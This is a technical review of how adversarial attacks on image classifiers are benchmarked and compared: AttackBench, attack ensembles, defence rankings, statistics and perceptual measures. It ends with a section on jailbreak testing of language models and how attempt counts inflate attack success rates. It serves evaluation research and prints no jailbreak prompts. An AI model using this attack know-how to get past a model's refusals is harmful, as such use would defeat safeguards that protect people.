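| DeepFool | Foolbox | 46.8 | 129 | 128 |

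DeepFool is the only minimum-norm attack in the table. The four highest-ranked attacks in ℓ∞ are all fixed-budget attacks, including the targeted version of APGD (97.6), which is not in the table. Using a separate ε for each image evidently removes the disadvantage that FGSM had in 2015. BIM, from 2016, comes within three points of APGD.

FGSM's lead over DeepFool seems to contradict the 2015 comparison, in which DeepFool found smaller perturbations on every network. The extended version's scores for each model show where the reversal comes from. All the figures below are for Foolbox's implementations. In ℓ2, Foolbox's FGSM moves along the gradient instead of its sign.

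| CIFAR-10 model | DeepFool, ℓ∞ | FGSM, ℓ∞ | DeepFool, ℓ2 | FGSM, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.0 | 56.2 | 67.2 | 45.5 |
| Provable training | 79.5 | 84.1 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| Adversarial training (David Stutz and colleagues) | 27.0 | 62.1 | 27.1 | 25.6 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 0.9 | 51.8 | 0.9 | 38.6 |
| Adversarial training (Zekai Wang and colleagues) | 59.7 | 60.3 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| Average | 46.8 | 62.9 | 40.6 | 38.2 |

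DeepFool still beats FGSM on the undefended network in both norms. The 2015 comparison also used normally trained networks, and its ranking holds here even with a fairer choice of ε for FGSM. In ℓ2, DeepFool does better on every network except k-Winners-Take-All. FGSM's large lead in ℓ∞ comes mainly from that network and the one by Stutz and colleagues.

The average therefore depends on which models are in the benchmark. Without the k-Winners-Take-All network, DeepFool's ℓ∞ average rises from 46.8 to 58.3, compared with 65.7 for FGSM. AdvLib's version of FAB scores 0.6 on that network and averages 78.3 over all five models, but 97.8 over the other four, slightly ahead of Foolbox's BIM. Averaging over models helps prevent an attack tailored to one model from ranking too high, but it also lets one unusual defence greatly lower the rank of a good attack.

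### An equal cap is not equal spending

Some attacks stop long before they reach the limit of 2,000 passes per image. In ℓ∞, FGSM uses 60 passes (3% of the limit), nearly all of them to try different values of ε. DeepFool uses 257 (13%), APGD uses 1,530, and BIM uses almost all 2,000.

DeepFool stops once the label changes, and its default code leaves the remaining passes unused. Excluding the k-Winners-Take-All network, it averages only 62 forward passes. More passes might improve its score. On the undefended network in ℓ∞, Foolbox's DeepFool scores 67.0 with 95 passes, while AdvLib's version of FAB, a related method that keeps searching after each success, scores 97.7 with 1,992. DeepFool's low score therefore fairly describes its default version, but it does not show how well the method would do if it used the whole allowance for restarts or further refinement.

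The number of passes also depends on the implementation. On the undefended network in ℓ2, the original DeepFool code and Foolbox's version both score 67.2, but the original uses 28 passes per image and Foolbox's uses 161. The version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) uses all 2,000 passes and scores only 47.9.

Attacks that make nearly the same number of passes can take very different amounts of time. In the ℓ∞ tests on Wang and colleagues' network, AdvLib's PGD took 282 seconds to make 1,990 passes, while ART's Carlini-Wagner attack took 2,314 seconds to make 1,979, about eight times as long.

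The optimality score does not include passes or time, which Cinà and colleagues report separately, so attacks with similar scores can differ greatly in speed. On ImageNet in ℓ1, APGD scores 98.0 and PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack, scores 97.3, but APGD takes three times as long. Recomputing the scores at caps of 100, 500 and 2,000 passes would show which attack is best for a given amount of computation, much as Dong and colleagues' attack-strength curves did for accuracy.

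### The same attack in different libraries

FGSM scores almost the same in all five libraries, as one would expect of a one-line formula. More complicated attacks vary much more:

| Attack, dataset and norm | Higher-scoring version | Lower-scoring version |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | Inventors' code, 90.9 | ART, 25.6 |
| APGD, ImageNet, ℓ2 | AdvLib, 95.9 | Inventors' code, 36.2 |
| APGD, ImageNet, ℓ∞ | AdvLib, 97.0 | Inventors' code, 39.1 |
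| BIM, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Foolbox, 88.3 | ART, 22.6 |
| FMN, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | AdvLib, 90.8 | Foolbox, 53.9 |

ART's BIM even scores lower in ℓ2 than the single-step FGSM, a warning sign according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

Cinà and colleagues attribute the ℓ1 gap for APGD to restarts. ART runs APGD from five random starting points by default, while the inventors' code uses one. Five restarts use five times as many passes at each ε, so the attack can reach the query limit before the search has tried smaller values of ε.

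This may not fully explain the gap, since ART's version used 1,176 passes per image on average, well below the cap. It scored 65 points less than the inventors' code in ℓ1, but only about 20 points less in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Some of the ℓ1 gap may come from comparing two different algorithms. The ranking lists the inventors' entry as APGD-ℓ1, a version designed for that norm, and ART's as plain APGD. According to Cinà and colleagues, the standard ℓ1 step works badly because it changes only one input value at a time and soon reaches the limits of the valid pixel range. APGD-ℓ1 changes many values at once.

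For the ImageNet gaps, Cinà and colleagues point to the loss. The inventors' code used cross-entropy and AdvLib's used DLR. Croce and Hein had also found DLR stronger on average, but the effect here is surprisingly large. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, the inventors' code scores 92.9 and AdvLib's about 91, so the same difference in loss did no harm there. Running AdvLib's code with cross-entropy on ImageNet would show how much of the 60-point gap comes from the loss. (The published ranking also lists the two ℓ2 versions together as giving similar results on ImageNet, which does not fit the scores of 95.9 and 36.2 in the text.)

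Sometimes the difference is in how the code computes a gradient. FAB and Carlini-Wagner both use the gradient of the difference between two logits. Some code computes the gradient of each logit separately and subtracts them, which gives the same result but takes two backward passes instead of one. With one forward pass per step, the extra backward pass reduces the number of steps allowed under the cap from 1,000 to 667.

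Other differences are bugs. The original code for the Brendel and Bethge attack crashes if any image in a batch is still correctly classified after the initial step. TorchAttacks' DeepFool can crash on certain labels, and Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN can crash when it projects a perturbation.

Even the batch size can affect an attack's results. In the main ℓ∞ tests, which processed 128 CIFAR-10 images at a time, TorchAttacks' APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes. Its success rate on the undefended network was 5.2%, the same as the network's error on clean images, so the attack caused no additional errors. In a separate test with one image at a time, the same library's APGD was among the best attacks, with a score of 98.5.

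The scores are also unreliable for attacks that fail on many images. By the formula, an attack that breaks nothing should score 0, but the extended version gives the failed runs scores between 56 and 66. On the undefended network, the attack that did nothing scores 66.0 and FGSM scores 56.2. This problem should matter less for the five attacks compared earlier in ℓ∞, which all succeeded on at least 97% of images when the perturbation size was unlimited.

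### Algorithms or code

Each AttackBench entry combines an algorithm, its default settings and one implementation. That suits someone who wants to download an attack and run it. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* against using library code without checking it, because public libraries often reimplement attacks without comparing the result with the original.

The ranking is weaker evidence about algorithms, because part of the apparent difference between libraries comes from hyperparameters such as the number of restarts and the loss, which a user could change in a line of code. Tuning each implementation first, as HO-FMN did for FMN, would reduce this effect but use far more computation.

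Taking the best implementation of each attack is a reasonable compromise, since a bug in one library is not a flaw in the method. Large gaps between these best implementations probably reflect the algorithms. In ℓ∞, the best multi-step attacks score more than 30 points higher than FGSM, whose score varies little between libraries.

Small gaps are harder to interpret. PGD as Mądry and colleagues defined it differs from BIM mainly in its random start. Foolbox's BIM scores 94.6 in ℓ∞, and the five versions of PGD average between 88.2 and 93.2. BIM is therefore 1.4 points ahead of the best PGD, while the best and worst PGD are 5.0 points apart. We cannot tell from these scores whether a random start helps or hurts. That would require running the same code with and without the random start.

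Some of AttackBench's authors helped invent attacks that it ranks first. Cinà and Pintor co-invented σ-zero, which ranks first in ℓ0 on both datasets. Jérôme Rony and Ismail Ben Ayed co-invented DDN, which ranks first in ℓ2, and they also wrote AdvLib. The cap of 2,000 passes matches the 1,000 steps common in these researchers' earlier papers, so it may suit their attacks better than a much smaller cap would. The code is public, so anyone can repeat the ranking with a different limit.

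## The 2026 proposal to replace single-budget rankings with attack ensembles and full curves

AttackBench ranks attacks one at a time. An evaluator who wants the tightest bound on a model's robustness can instead run several attacks and keep the smallest perturbation for each image. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Luca Scionis, Luca Melis and colleagues developed a way to choose such an ensemble under a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They then ranked 30 defended models by their whole accuracy-perturbation curves instead of picking one ε.

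### Dividing the queries among attacks

The pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, three to six of which work in any given norm. Scionis and colleagues ran each attack for up to 1,000 queries per image. Where an attack allowed it, they added runs from five random starting points. They also added runs targeting each of the nine most likely wrong labels. Every ten queries, they saved the size of the smallest perturbation found so far. They could use these records to see what shorter runs would have achieved and to compare many ensembles without attacking the models again.

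They built each ensemble with a greedy procedure:

1. Start with no attacks.
2. Consider lengthening each run in the pool, or adding a new one, in steps of 100 queries up to 1,000.
3. For each option, compute the gain in the ensemble's optimality score (its closeness to the attack frontier), averaged over a set of training models, and divide it by the extra queries.
4. Choose the option with the highest ratio, and repeat until the queries run out or nothing helps.

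Suppose attack A alone scores 90% after 100 queries and 93% after 400, while attack B alone scores 80% after 100. The procedure first gives A 100 queries. If adding 100 queries of B would then raise the score to 94%, that is a gain of 4 points, whereas extending A to 400 would gain only 3 points for 300 more queries. The procedure therefore adds B. Although B is weaker alone, it adds more per query because it does better on some of the images where A does badly.

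In ℓ∞, the procedure divided the queries as follows, counting restarts and runs towards chosen labels:

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| PDPGD | 0 | 0 | 3,500 |
| APGDmin, cross-entropy loss | 800 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| APGDmin, DLR loss | 2,400 | 4,200 | 4,300 |

Each ensemble extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and continue later. In ℓ2, none of the three ensembles includes DDN, although AttackBench ranks it first among individual attacks in that norm.

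In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used a similar rule at a single ε, choosing the attack that broke the most additional images per step. They proved that, on the images used to build it, their ensemble breaks at least 63% as many as the best possible ensemble with the same number of steps. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an attack adds no more to a large ensemble than to a smaller one inside it. The optimality score has this property too, because only the smallest distance on each image counts. But the proof does not cover the 2026 procedure's extra rules, such as allowing restarts only after the attack's ordinary run, and Scionis and colleagues claim no such guarantee.

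### APGD without a fixed budget

APGD, the attack behind two of AutoAttack's four parts, needs a fixed ε. A search over ten values of ε would leave only 50 steps for each value under a limit of 1,000 queries. The new version, APGDmin, instead adjusts ε for each image during a single run of 500 steps:

- It estimates the first ε and then shrinks or enlarges it much as FMN does.
- It changes the step size in proportion to ε.
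- At checkpoints, it halves the step size and continues from the best adversarial example.

In ℓ1, APGDmin also keeps the step that changes many values at once. The two versions of APGDmin use 7,500 of the 12,000 queries in the largest ℓ∞ ensemble.

### Results on 13 held-out defences

Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles using 17 of the 30 defences (12 CIFAR-10 models and five ImageNet models) and kept the other 13 for testing (eight CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet). The ensembles' average optimality scores on the two sets differed by less than 0.4 percentage points in every norm. However, nine of the 13 test models come from the same paper or code library as a model used to build the ensembles, so the test provides less evidence about how the ensembles perform on unfamiliar kinds of defence.

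These are the test results for the 12,000-query ensembles:

| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average optimality score, AutoAttack | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Average optimality score, ensemble | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Models on which the ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack over the curve | 13 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| The same at AutoAttack's standard ε | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
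| Ensemble's average accuracy at that ε, compared with AutoAttack's | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

The ensemble is clearly stronger in ℓ2, where it lowers accuracy on one ImageNet model from 20.3% to 15.5%. In ℓ∞ at the standard ε, its five successes consist of four exact ties and one strict improvement. AutoAttack therefore remains the slightly stronger test of ℓ∞ robustness at this ε, which is what most of these defences are claimed to provide.

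AutoAttack does not return distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε for each model and joined the accuracies with straight lines, which can distort the area under the curve. Suppose accuracy is 30% at ε = 1, 16% at 1.5 and 10% at 2. If 1.5 is not tested, the straight line gives 20% there, and the area between 1 and 2 becomes 0.20 instead of 0.18, which makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. Where the true curve lies above the line, the measured area is too small and AutoAttack looks stronger than it is.

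In ℓ1 and ℓ2, the results at the standard ε confirm the ensemble's advantage without any interpolation. In ℓ∞, the ensemble does worse at the standard ε, and its average score is only about 0.3 points ahead of the curve's, so interpolation could account for some or all of that lead. Computing the ensemble's area from the same ten points would test this.

The attack frontier also slightly favours the ensembles because it includes the best distances from the pool of attacks that supplied them, but none of AutoAttack's perturbations. On the held-out ImageNet model by Engstrom and colleagues, AutoAttack lowered ℓ∞ accuracy to 32.2%, while the ensemble lowered it only to 33.1%. Adding AutoAttack's successes to the frontier would probably lower the ensemble's score on that model.

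Whether AutoAttack or the largest ensemble needs fewer queries depends on the task. For one ε in ℓ∞, AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image on the test models, because it stops attacking an image once the model misclassifies it. The largest ensemble always uses 12,000. For a whole curve, AutoAttack has to run again at each ε. If on average about half the images are still classified correctly after each run, ten runs take roughly 50,000 queries per image.

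The ensembles' query limits also don't count the computation needed to build them. In ℓ∞, running all four attacks in the table with every restart and wrong label would take 60,000 queries per image on each training model. Someone testing a new defence does not have to repeat these runs, but without them cannot directly measure how close the ensemble comes to the frontier on that model.

The pool is also limited to white-box attacks that follow gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore cannot faithfully test defences that rely on gradient masking. For these defences, as in AttackBench, a high optimality score does not show that the curve is accurate. Adding distances from AutoAttack's gradient-free Square attack to the pool would reduce this risk.

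### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank defences, Scionis and colleagues introduced the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). For each image, they take the ensemble's distance on every model and keep the largest. The curve of these distances is the defence frontier, which describes an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real one. The index is

DOI = (area under the model's curve) / (area under the defence frontier)

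with both areas running until the frontier reaches zero accuracy. A DOI of 1 (or 100%) would mean that one model was the most robust on every image.

The area under a full curve is the mean distance. On every image, the frontier's distance is at least as long as any model's, so the range never cuts off part of a model's curve. DOI is therefore the model's mean distance divided by the frontier's mean distance, provided the attacks eventually succeed on every image.

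Take two models and four images:

| | Distances | Mean | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1, 1, 1, 9 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Model Q | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0.53 |
| Frontier | 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3.75 | 1 |

P ranks first even though its accuracy at ε = 1 is 25% and Q's is 100%. Like the area measure of Bouniot and colleagues, DOI gives every budget equal weight, so one very robust image can outweigh three fragile ones.

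DOI depends on which defences are in the pool. If a third model had a distance of 9 on every image, DOI would fall to 0.33 for P and 0.22 for Q, though their order would stay the same because every model's area is divided by the same number. But in AttackBench, adding a new attack can make two older attacks swap ranks. Scionis and colleagues released a fixed reference pool so that new defences are compared against the same frontier.

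Extra queries had little effect on the rankings, which were the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries for six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset. The largest changes were in ℓ0 on CIFAR-10, where a network by Maini and colleagues rose from 60.8 to 64.6. More queries cannot have increased the network's distances, so the frontier must have shrunk by a larger proportion than they did.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 defences using a related measure, the competitiveness ratio. This is a defence's accuracy under an attack divided by the best accuracy that any model achieves under the same attack. The paper covered nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Averaging these ratios gives more weight to strong attacks than dividing the total accuracies, as DOI in effect does with areas. If the best accuracies at two strengths are 80% and 10%, and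 a defence reaches 80% and 5%, its average ratio is 75%, while dividing the totals gives 94%. The paper also reported each defence's worst ratio, because a good average can hide a complete failure against one type of attack.

### How rankings change with ε and with the norm

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the models by AutoAttack accuracy at ten values of ε. In ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places over the range. In ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two places.

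Some of these differences are large. At the standard ε of 0.5 in ℓ2, a CIFAR-10 network by Wang and colleagues is 11.4 points more accurate than the one by Maini and colleagues, but it is less accurate at larger budgets. A network by Jiang and colleagues, trained against ℓ1 attacks, ranks 14th at the standard ε and third by DOI.

Other moves may be trivial, because the number of places a network moves does not measure the difference in robustness. Eleven of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences have similar average distances, with ℓ2 DOIs between 54.2 and 60.5, so a small change in accuracy can move a network several places. At the largest budgets, few images are still classified correctly by any model, and a handful of them can decide the order.

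In ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues report only one pair of models whose order reverses beyond the standard ε. Both are ImageNet networks, one by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues and one by Chen and colleagues. A leaderboard at the standard ε would then give the right order at larger budgets for almost every pair. But their own results imply that more ℓ∞ curves cross somewhere:

| Networks | Accuracy at the standard ε | DOI |
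|---|---|---|
| Xu and Pang, CIFAR-10 | 64.7% and 62.6% | 79.5 and 81.7 |
| Cui and Gowal, CIFAR-10 | 67.9% and 66.7% | 83.8 and 87.7 |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and Singh, ImageNet | 54.1% and 51.3% | 75.0 and 79.5 |
| Debenedetti and Chen, ImageNet | 46.1% and 45.3% | 65.9 and 74.1 |

In each pair, the first network is more accurate at the standard ε, but the second has the larger mean distance. The second network's curve must therefore be higher at some other ε. These figures do not show whether the curves cross below or above the standard ε. For the last pair, the mean distances differ by about 12%. If the second network led only at smaller budgets, its lead there would have to be large to produce that difference, so the curves seem more likely to cross above the standard ε.

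The choice of norm changes the ranking more than the choice of ε does in ℓ∞. These are the DOI ranks of five CIFAR-10 networks among the 20:

| Network | Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| Jiang | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Zhong (TRADES version) | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Rade | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Maini | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

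The Maini network ranks 15th in ℓ∞ even though it was trained against several norms. On ImageNet, the rankings agree much better across norms, and three networks by Singh and colleagues are in the top four in every norm. This may be because all ten ImageNet defences were trained against ℓ∞, whereas the CIFAR-10 defences were trained against a mix of norms. DOI gives one ranking per norm, so a user still has to decide which norm matters.

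### Rejecting a weak defence early

Each ensemble contains the smaller ones, so extra queries can lower a model's curve but never raise it. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation by testing an established defence with 12,000 queries and a new one with only 4,000. If the new defence's curve is already lower everywhere, the remaining 8,000 queries cannot change the ranking. For example, the ℓ∞ curve of the Maini network after 4,000 queries lies entirely below that of the Gowal network after 12,000.

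This shows which defence would rank higher after the full test, but not which is more robust, because the established defence's curve is also only an upper bound on its robustness. The argument is reliable only if the established defence has already been tested against attacks strong enough to expose its weaknesses.

A high curve from a test that uses little compute does not justify accepting a new defence. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 pretrained image networks at a fixed ℓ2 budget of 0.25 with PGD runs of 10 and 200 steps. Of the images it classified correctly before the attack, one network still classified 60.1% correctly after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200. Another network's accuracy fell by only 2.0 percentage points between the two runs. Across all 42 networks, accuracy after 10 steps did not predict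 the size of this fall (rank correlation −0.006).

Huang and colleagues found a better warning sign in the same short test. They measured how much further ten steps reduced the correct label's lead than one step did, scaled so that networks could be compared. Its rank correlation with the later fall was 0.81. When they used this measure to pick 11 networks for longer testing, all 11 were among the 17 that lost at least 20 points, while picking by accuracy found only five of the 17.

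Extra queries made much less difference for most of the networks in *Adversarial Frontiers*. At the standard ε in ℓ∞, going from 4,000 to 12,000 queries lowered accuracy on the 13 test models by at most 0.6 points. In ℓ1, the largest drop was 3.2 points. Even the smallest ensemble tests a model far more thoroughly than ten steps of PGD.

### Sampling error with 1,000 images

Scionis and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 images, and a different thousand would have given somewhat different accuracies. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error is

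SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images, and an approximate 95% interval extends 3.1 points either way. With all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the standard error would be 0.5 points. A 95% band for the whole curve is wider because it has to hold at every ε at once. For 1,000 images, a general bound gives a band of 4.3 points either way.

Two models tested on different images would need a larger gap, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points when both are near 50% accuracy. Models tested on the same images tend to fail on the same difficult ones, which reduces this standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends such paired comparisons for language models, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the gain in precision as "free". The same statistics apply to images that a model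 classifies correctly or incorrectly.

If only model A is correct on b images and only model B on c images, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose A has 52% accuracy and B has 50%. If they disagree on 100 of the 1,000 images, with A right on 60 and B on 40, the standard error is 1.0 point and the 2-point gap is borderline significant. If they disagree on 300 images, with A right on 160 and B on 140, the standard error is 1.7 points and the gap could easily be chance. We need the results for individual images to tell these cases apart, so the 1.2-point gap between the Cui and Gowal networks does not establish which is better at the standard ε.

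Paired comparison is especially precise for two attacks on the same model. On the ImageNet network by Engstrom and colleagues, accuracy was 0.9 points lower under AutoAttack than under the ensemble, a difference of nine images. If the ensemble broke no image that AutoAttack missed, the standard error of this difference is 0.3 points.

Comparisons of training methods are subject to random error from the training seed as well as from image sampling. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured certified robustness, the share of inputs on which a mathematical proof rules out every error within ε, in networks trained with different random seeds. On MNIST, the standard deviation between seeds exceeded 9.85 points, the largest improvement reported in any of 11 papers on certified training. Accuracy under attack may vary less, since certified robustness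 also depends on how well the proof works for each network. But DOI ranks individual trained networks, and testing one network on more images would not show whether its training method would again produce the higher-ranked network with another seed.

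## Where perturbation size is not a common scale

Every accuracy-perturbation curve treats perturbations of the same size as equally serious. Testing more images makes a curve more precise but cannot show whether that assumption holds. The assumption can fail even within one norm, because attacks can distribute the same amount of change across an image in different ways. For attacks on language models, there is no agreed measure of perturbation size.

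### Fooling rate against image similarity

In *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021) compared attacks at settings where each one changed the predicted label of almost every image. They did this, rather than use ε as the common scale, because the attacks had different hyperparameters. On ImageNet, ε was 0.5 for FGSM, 0.03 for PGD in ℓ∞, 5 for PGD in ℓ2, and 100 for FGM, a one-step ℓ2 attack. For their own attack, FPGAP, ε was 0.005, but there it limits a loss of image similarity. These values are not all in the same units, so they do not show which attack changed the images least.

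The researchers therefore plotted two similarity measures, averaged over the images, against the fooling rate (the share of all images whose predicted label changed). The first is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For d pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(‖δ‖₂² / d)

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. For images of one size, PSNR is just the ℓ2 norm on a logarithmic scale. The structural similarity index (SSIM) instead compares small patches, X and Y, at the same place in the two images:

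SSIM = (2μ_X μ_Y + c₁)/(μ_X² + μ_Y² + c₁) · (2s_XY + c₂)/(s_X² + s_Y² + c₂)

Here μ is a patch's mean, s² its variance and s_XY the covariance of the two patches. The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the denominators away from zero. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure. Averaging over all patches gives the SSIM of the two images, which is 1 if they are identical.

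In a patch with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, adding 0.1 to every pixel only makes the patch brighter, and the SSIM is about 0.98. Adding 0.1 to a random half of the pixels and subtracting 0.1 from the rest gives an SSIM of about 0.67, even though both changes have an ℓ∞ size of 0.1, the same ℓ2 size and a PSNR of 20 dB.

The choice of measure also affects the ranking of attacks. These are the fooling rates on ImageNet:

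| Attack | At an average SSIM of 0.998 | At an average PSNR of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 82.7% | 48.2% |
| FGM | 79.0% | 66.4% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 92.3% | 49.4% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 97.6% | 74.5% |
| FPGAP | 100% | 100% |

PGD in ℓ∞ is 13 points ahead of FGM at equal SSIM and 17 points behind at equal PSNR. PSNR is a form of ℓ2 distance, so it should favour ℓ2 attacks. But the lower fooling rates in the last column suggest that the perturbations there were also smaller, so the ranking may have changed because the two attacks' curves cross. A PSNR of 65 corresponds to a typical change of 0.14 on the scale from 0 to 255, and rounding the pixels would probably remove much of the perturbation.

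FGPAP's lead is also hard to interpret. FGPAP stops as soon as the label changes, whereas FGSM and FGM apply one ε to all images, so averaging the similarity gives FGPAP the same advantage that DeepFool had over FGSM in 2015.

SSIM also depends on choices such as the patch size, the constants and how colour is treated. Learned measures depend on which neural network is used. The best known is LPIPS, which compares two images using a network's internal representations. Lower values mean the images are more similar. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes LPIPS as closer to human perception than traditional measures.

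LPIPS and SSIM can disagree considerably. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) compared two attacks at the same ε. Both made a detector of AI-generated images no better than guessing and had an SSIM of about 0.96, but LPIPS was 0.24 for one and 0.38 for the other. In *RAID* (2025), a dataset of adversarial images for testing such detectors, the average LPIPS is also 0.24, but SSIM is only 0.63. Either the perturbations differ in kind, or the two studies computed the measures differently.

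An attacker can also target the measure itself. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that LPIPS and DreamSim, a newer learned measure, are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. An attack that optimises its LPIPS value could therefore look better on the plot without making its perturbations harder to see.

### Attacks that an ℓp axis cannot place

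If an image consists of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The ℓ∞ size of this change is 1, the largest possible, although a person would see the same stripes. Small rotations have a similar effect wherever an image has sharp edges. We can measure a rotation in degrees, but we have no rule for deciding how many degrees are as serious as an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255.

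*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that cropping an ordinary picture by two pixels and resizing it gave an LPIPS of 0.074, compared with an average of 0.067 for adversarial perturbations at 8/255. The crop moves edges, so its ℓ∞ size would usually be much larger than 8/255.

Adversarial patches, which work like stickers, cover a small area but can change the pixels there completely, so their ℓ∞ size is close to the maximum. Their ℓ0 norm is the same as that of an equal number of changed pixels scattered over the image, though scattered pixels look quite different and are much harder to put on a real object.

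Other attacks change what the picture shows, for example by recolouring a wall or redrawing the background. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) counts such an attack as successful if the model mislabels the image while people still give it its original label and, on average, rate it almost as unmodified as real images. Some of these attacks have an ℓp-norm budget, but it applies to an image generator's internal representation and does not limit the pixel changes.

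### How well size and similarity track human judgement

Šircelj and Skočaj's poster gave no numbers for its survey, but more recent studies report theirs. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether each of 50 bird pictures was perturbed. The pictures were ten photographs in five versions: unchanged, and attacked at ε = 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People identified most of the perturbed pictures at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. Visibility therefore increased with ε when the kind of attack stayed the same.

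A perturbation with the same ε can be much harder to notice in another study. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants identified only 27.4% of one attack's images at ε = 8 and 42% at ε = 16. The bird study may have made detection easier, because participants also saw the clean version of every photograph and four out of five pictures were perturbed. The two studies also used different attacks and pictures.

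A second test in the 2026 paper held ε at 16 and varied the attack. Ten people each saw ten images from each of four attacks and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because each person had to pick half the images, these rates show which attacks were easier to notice but not how often people would notice each one by itself. The large difference at a single ε is still direct evidence that perturbations of equal size can differ in visibility.

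Fazlija and colleagues ran a larger study of attacks outside ℓp norms. They tested three attacks that change colours and three that use image-generating diffusion models. The 346 participants each rated 50 real images and 50 images from one attack on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack counted as imperceptible if its average rating was within 0.2 points of the average for real images. None of the six met this threshold, and the smallest gap was 1.1 points. The attack that fooled the model most often, on 92% of images, also had the lowest human rating, −1.69.

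They then checked 15 similarity measures, including SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS, against the human ratings of individual images, and none was reliable for all six attacks. TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality, was the most consistent, but its rank correlation with the ratings was rarely above 0.3. It was 0.46 for one attack and close to zero for three others.

Random variation in the ratings must have lowered some of these correlations, because each adversarial image had only about three ratings on average. But one of the attacks with a correlation near zero had about ten ratings per image, so random variation cannot be the whole explanation. The study also did not test small ℓp perturbations, so it does not show how well the measures track their visibility.

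Human ratings could serve as the horizontal axis, but Fazlija and colleagues estimate the cost at about £215 per attack. A curve with ten perturbation strengths would then cost over £2,000. Some authors instead limit their claims to what they measured. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) found that limiting the largest pixel changes reduced perceptual distance at a matched ℓ1 size, but it does not claim that people would notice the changes less.

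### Success rates for language models

Researchers test language models with jailbreaks, inputs meant to make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why these tests have no perturbation budget. An attack on an image classifier has to stay near the original image, because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack. A language model should not produce harmful output for any input, so there is no original to stay near. Counting the changed characters would not help either, because a small edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence and a complete rewrite can preserve it.

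Most studies therefore report an attack success rate. The denominator is usually the number of harmful requests, and a request counts as a success if at least one attempt works. The number of attempts is then a hidden setting. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

At 5% per attempt, 50 attempts give 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But an average of 5% across requests does not determine the result, as three imaginary models show:

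| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every request | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% on half the requests, 0 on the others | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 100% on 5% of requests, 0 on the others | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that a published comparison gave two methods different numbers of attempts. The method with an 89% success rate had 392 responses per request, while the method with a 31% success rate had one. With 392 independent responses, even a 1% chance of success per response gives at least one success 98% of the time.

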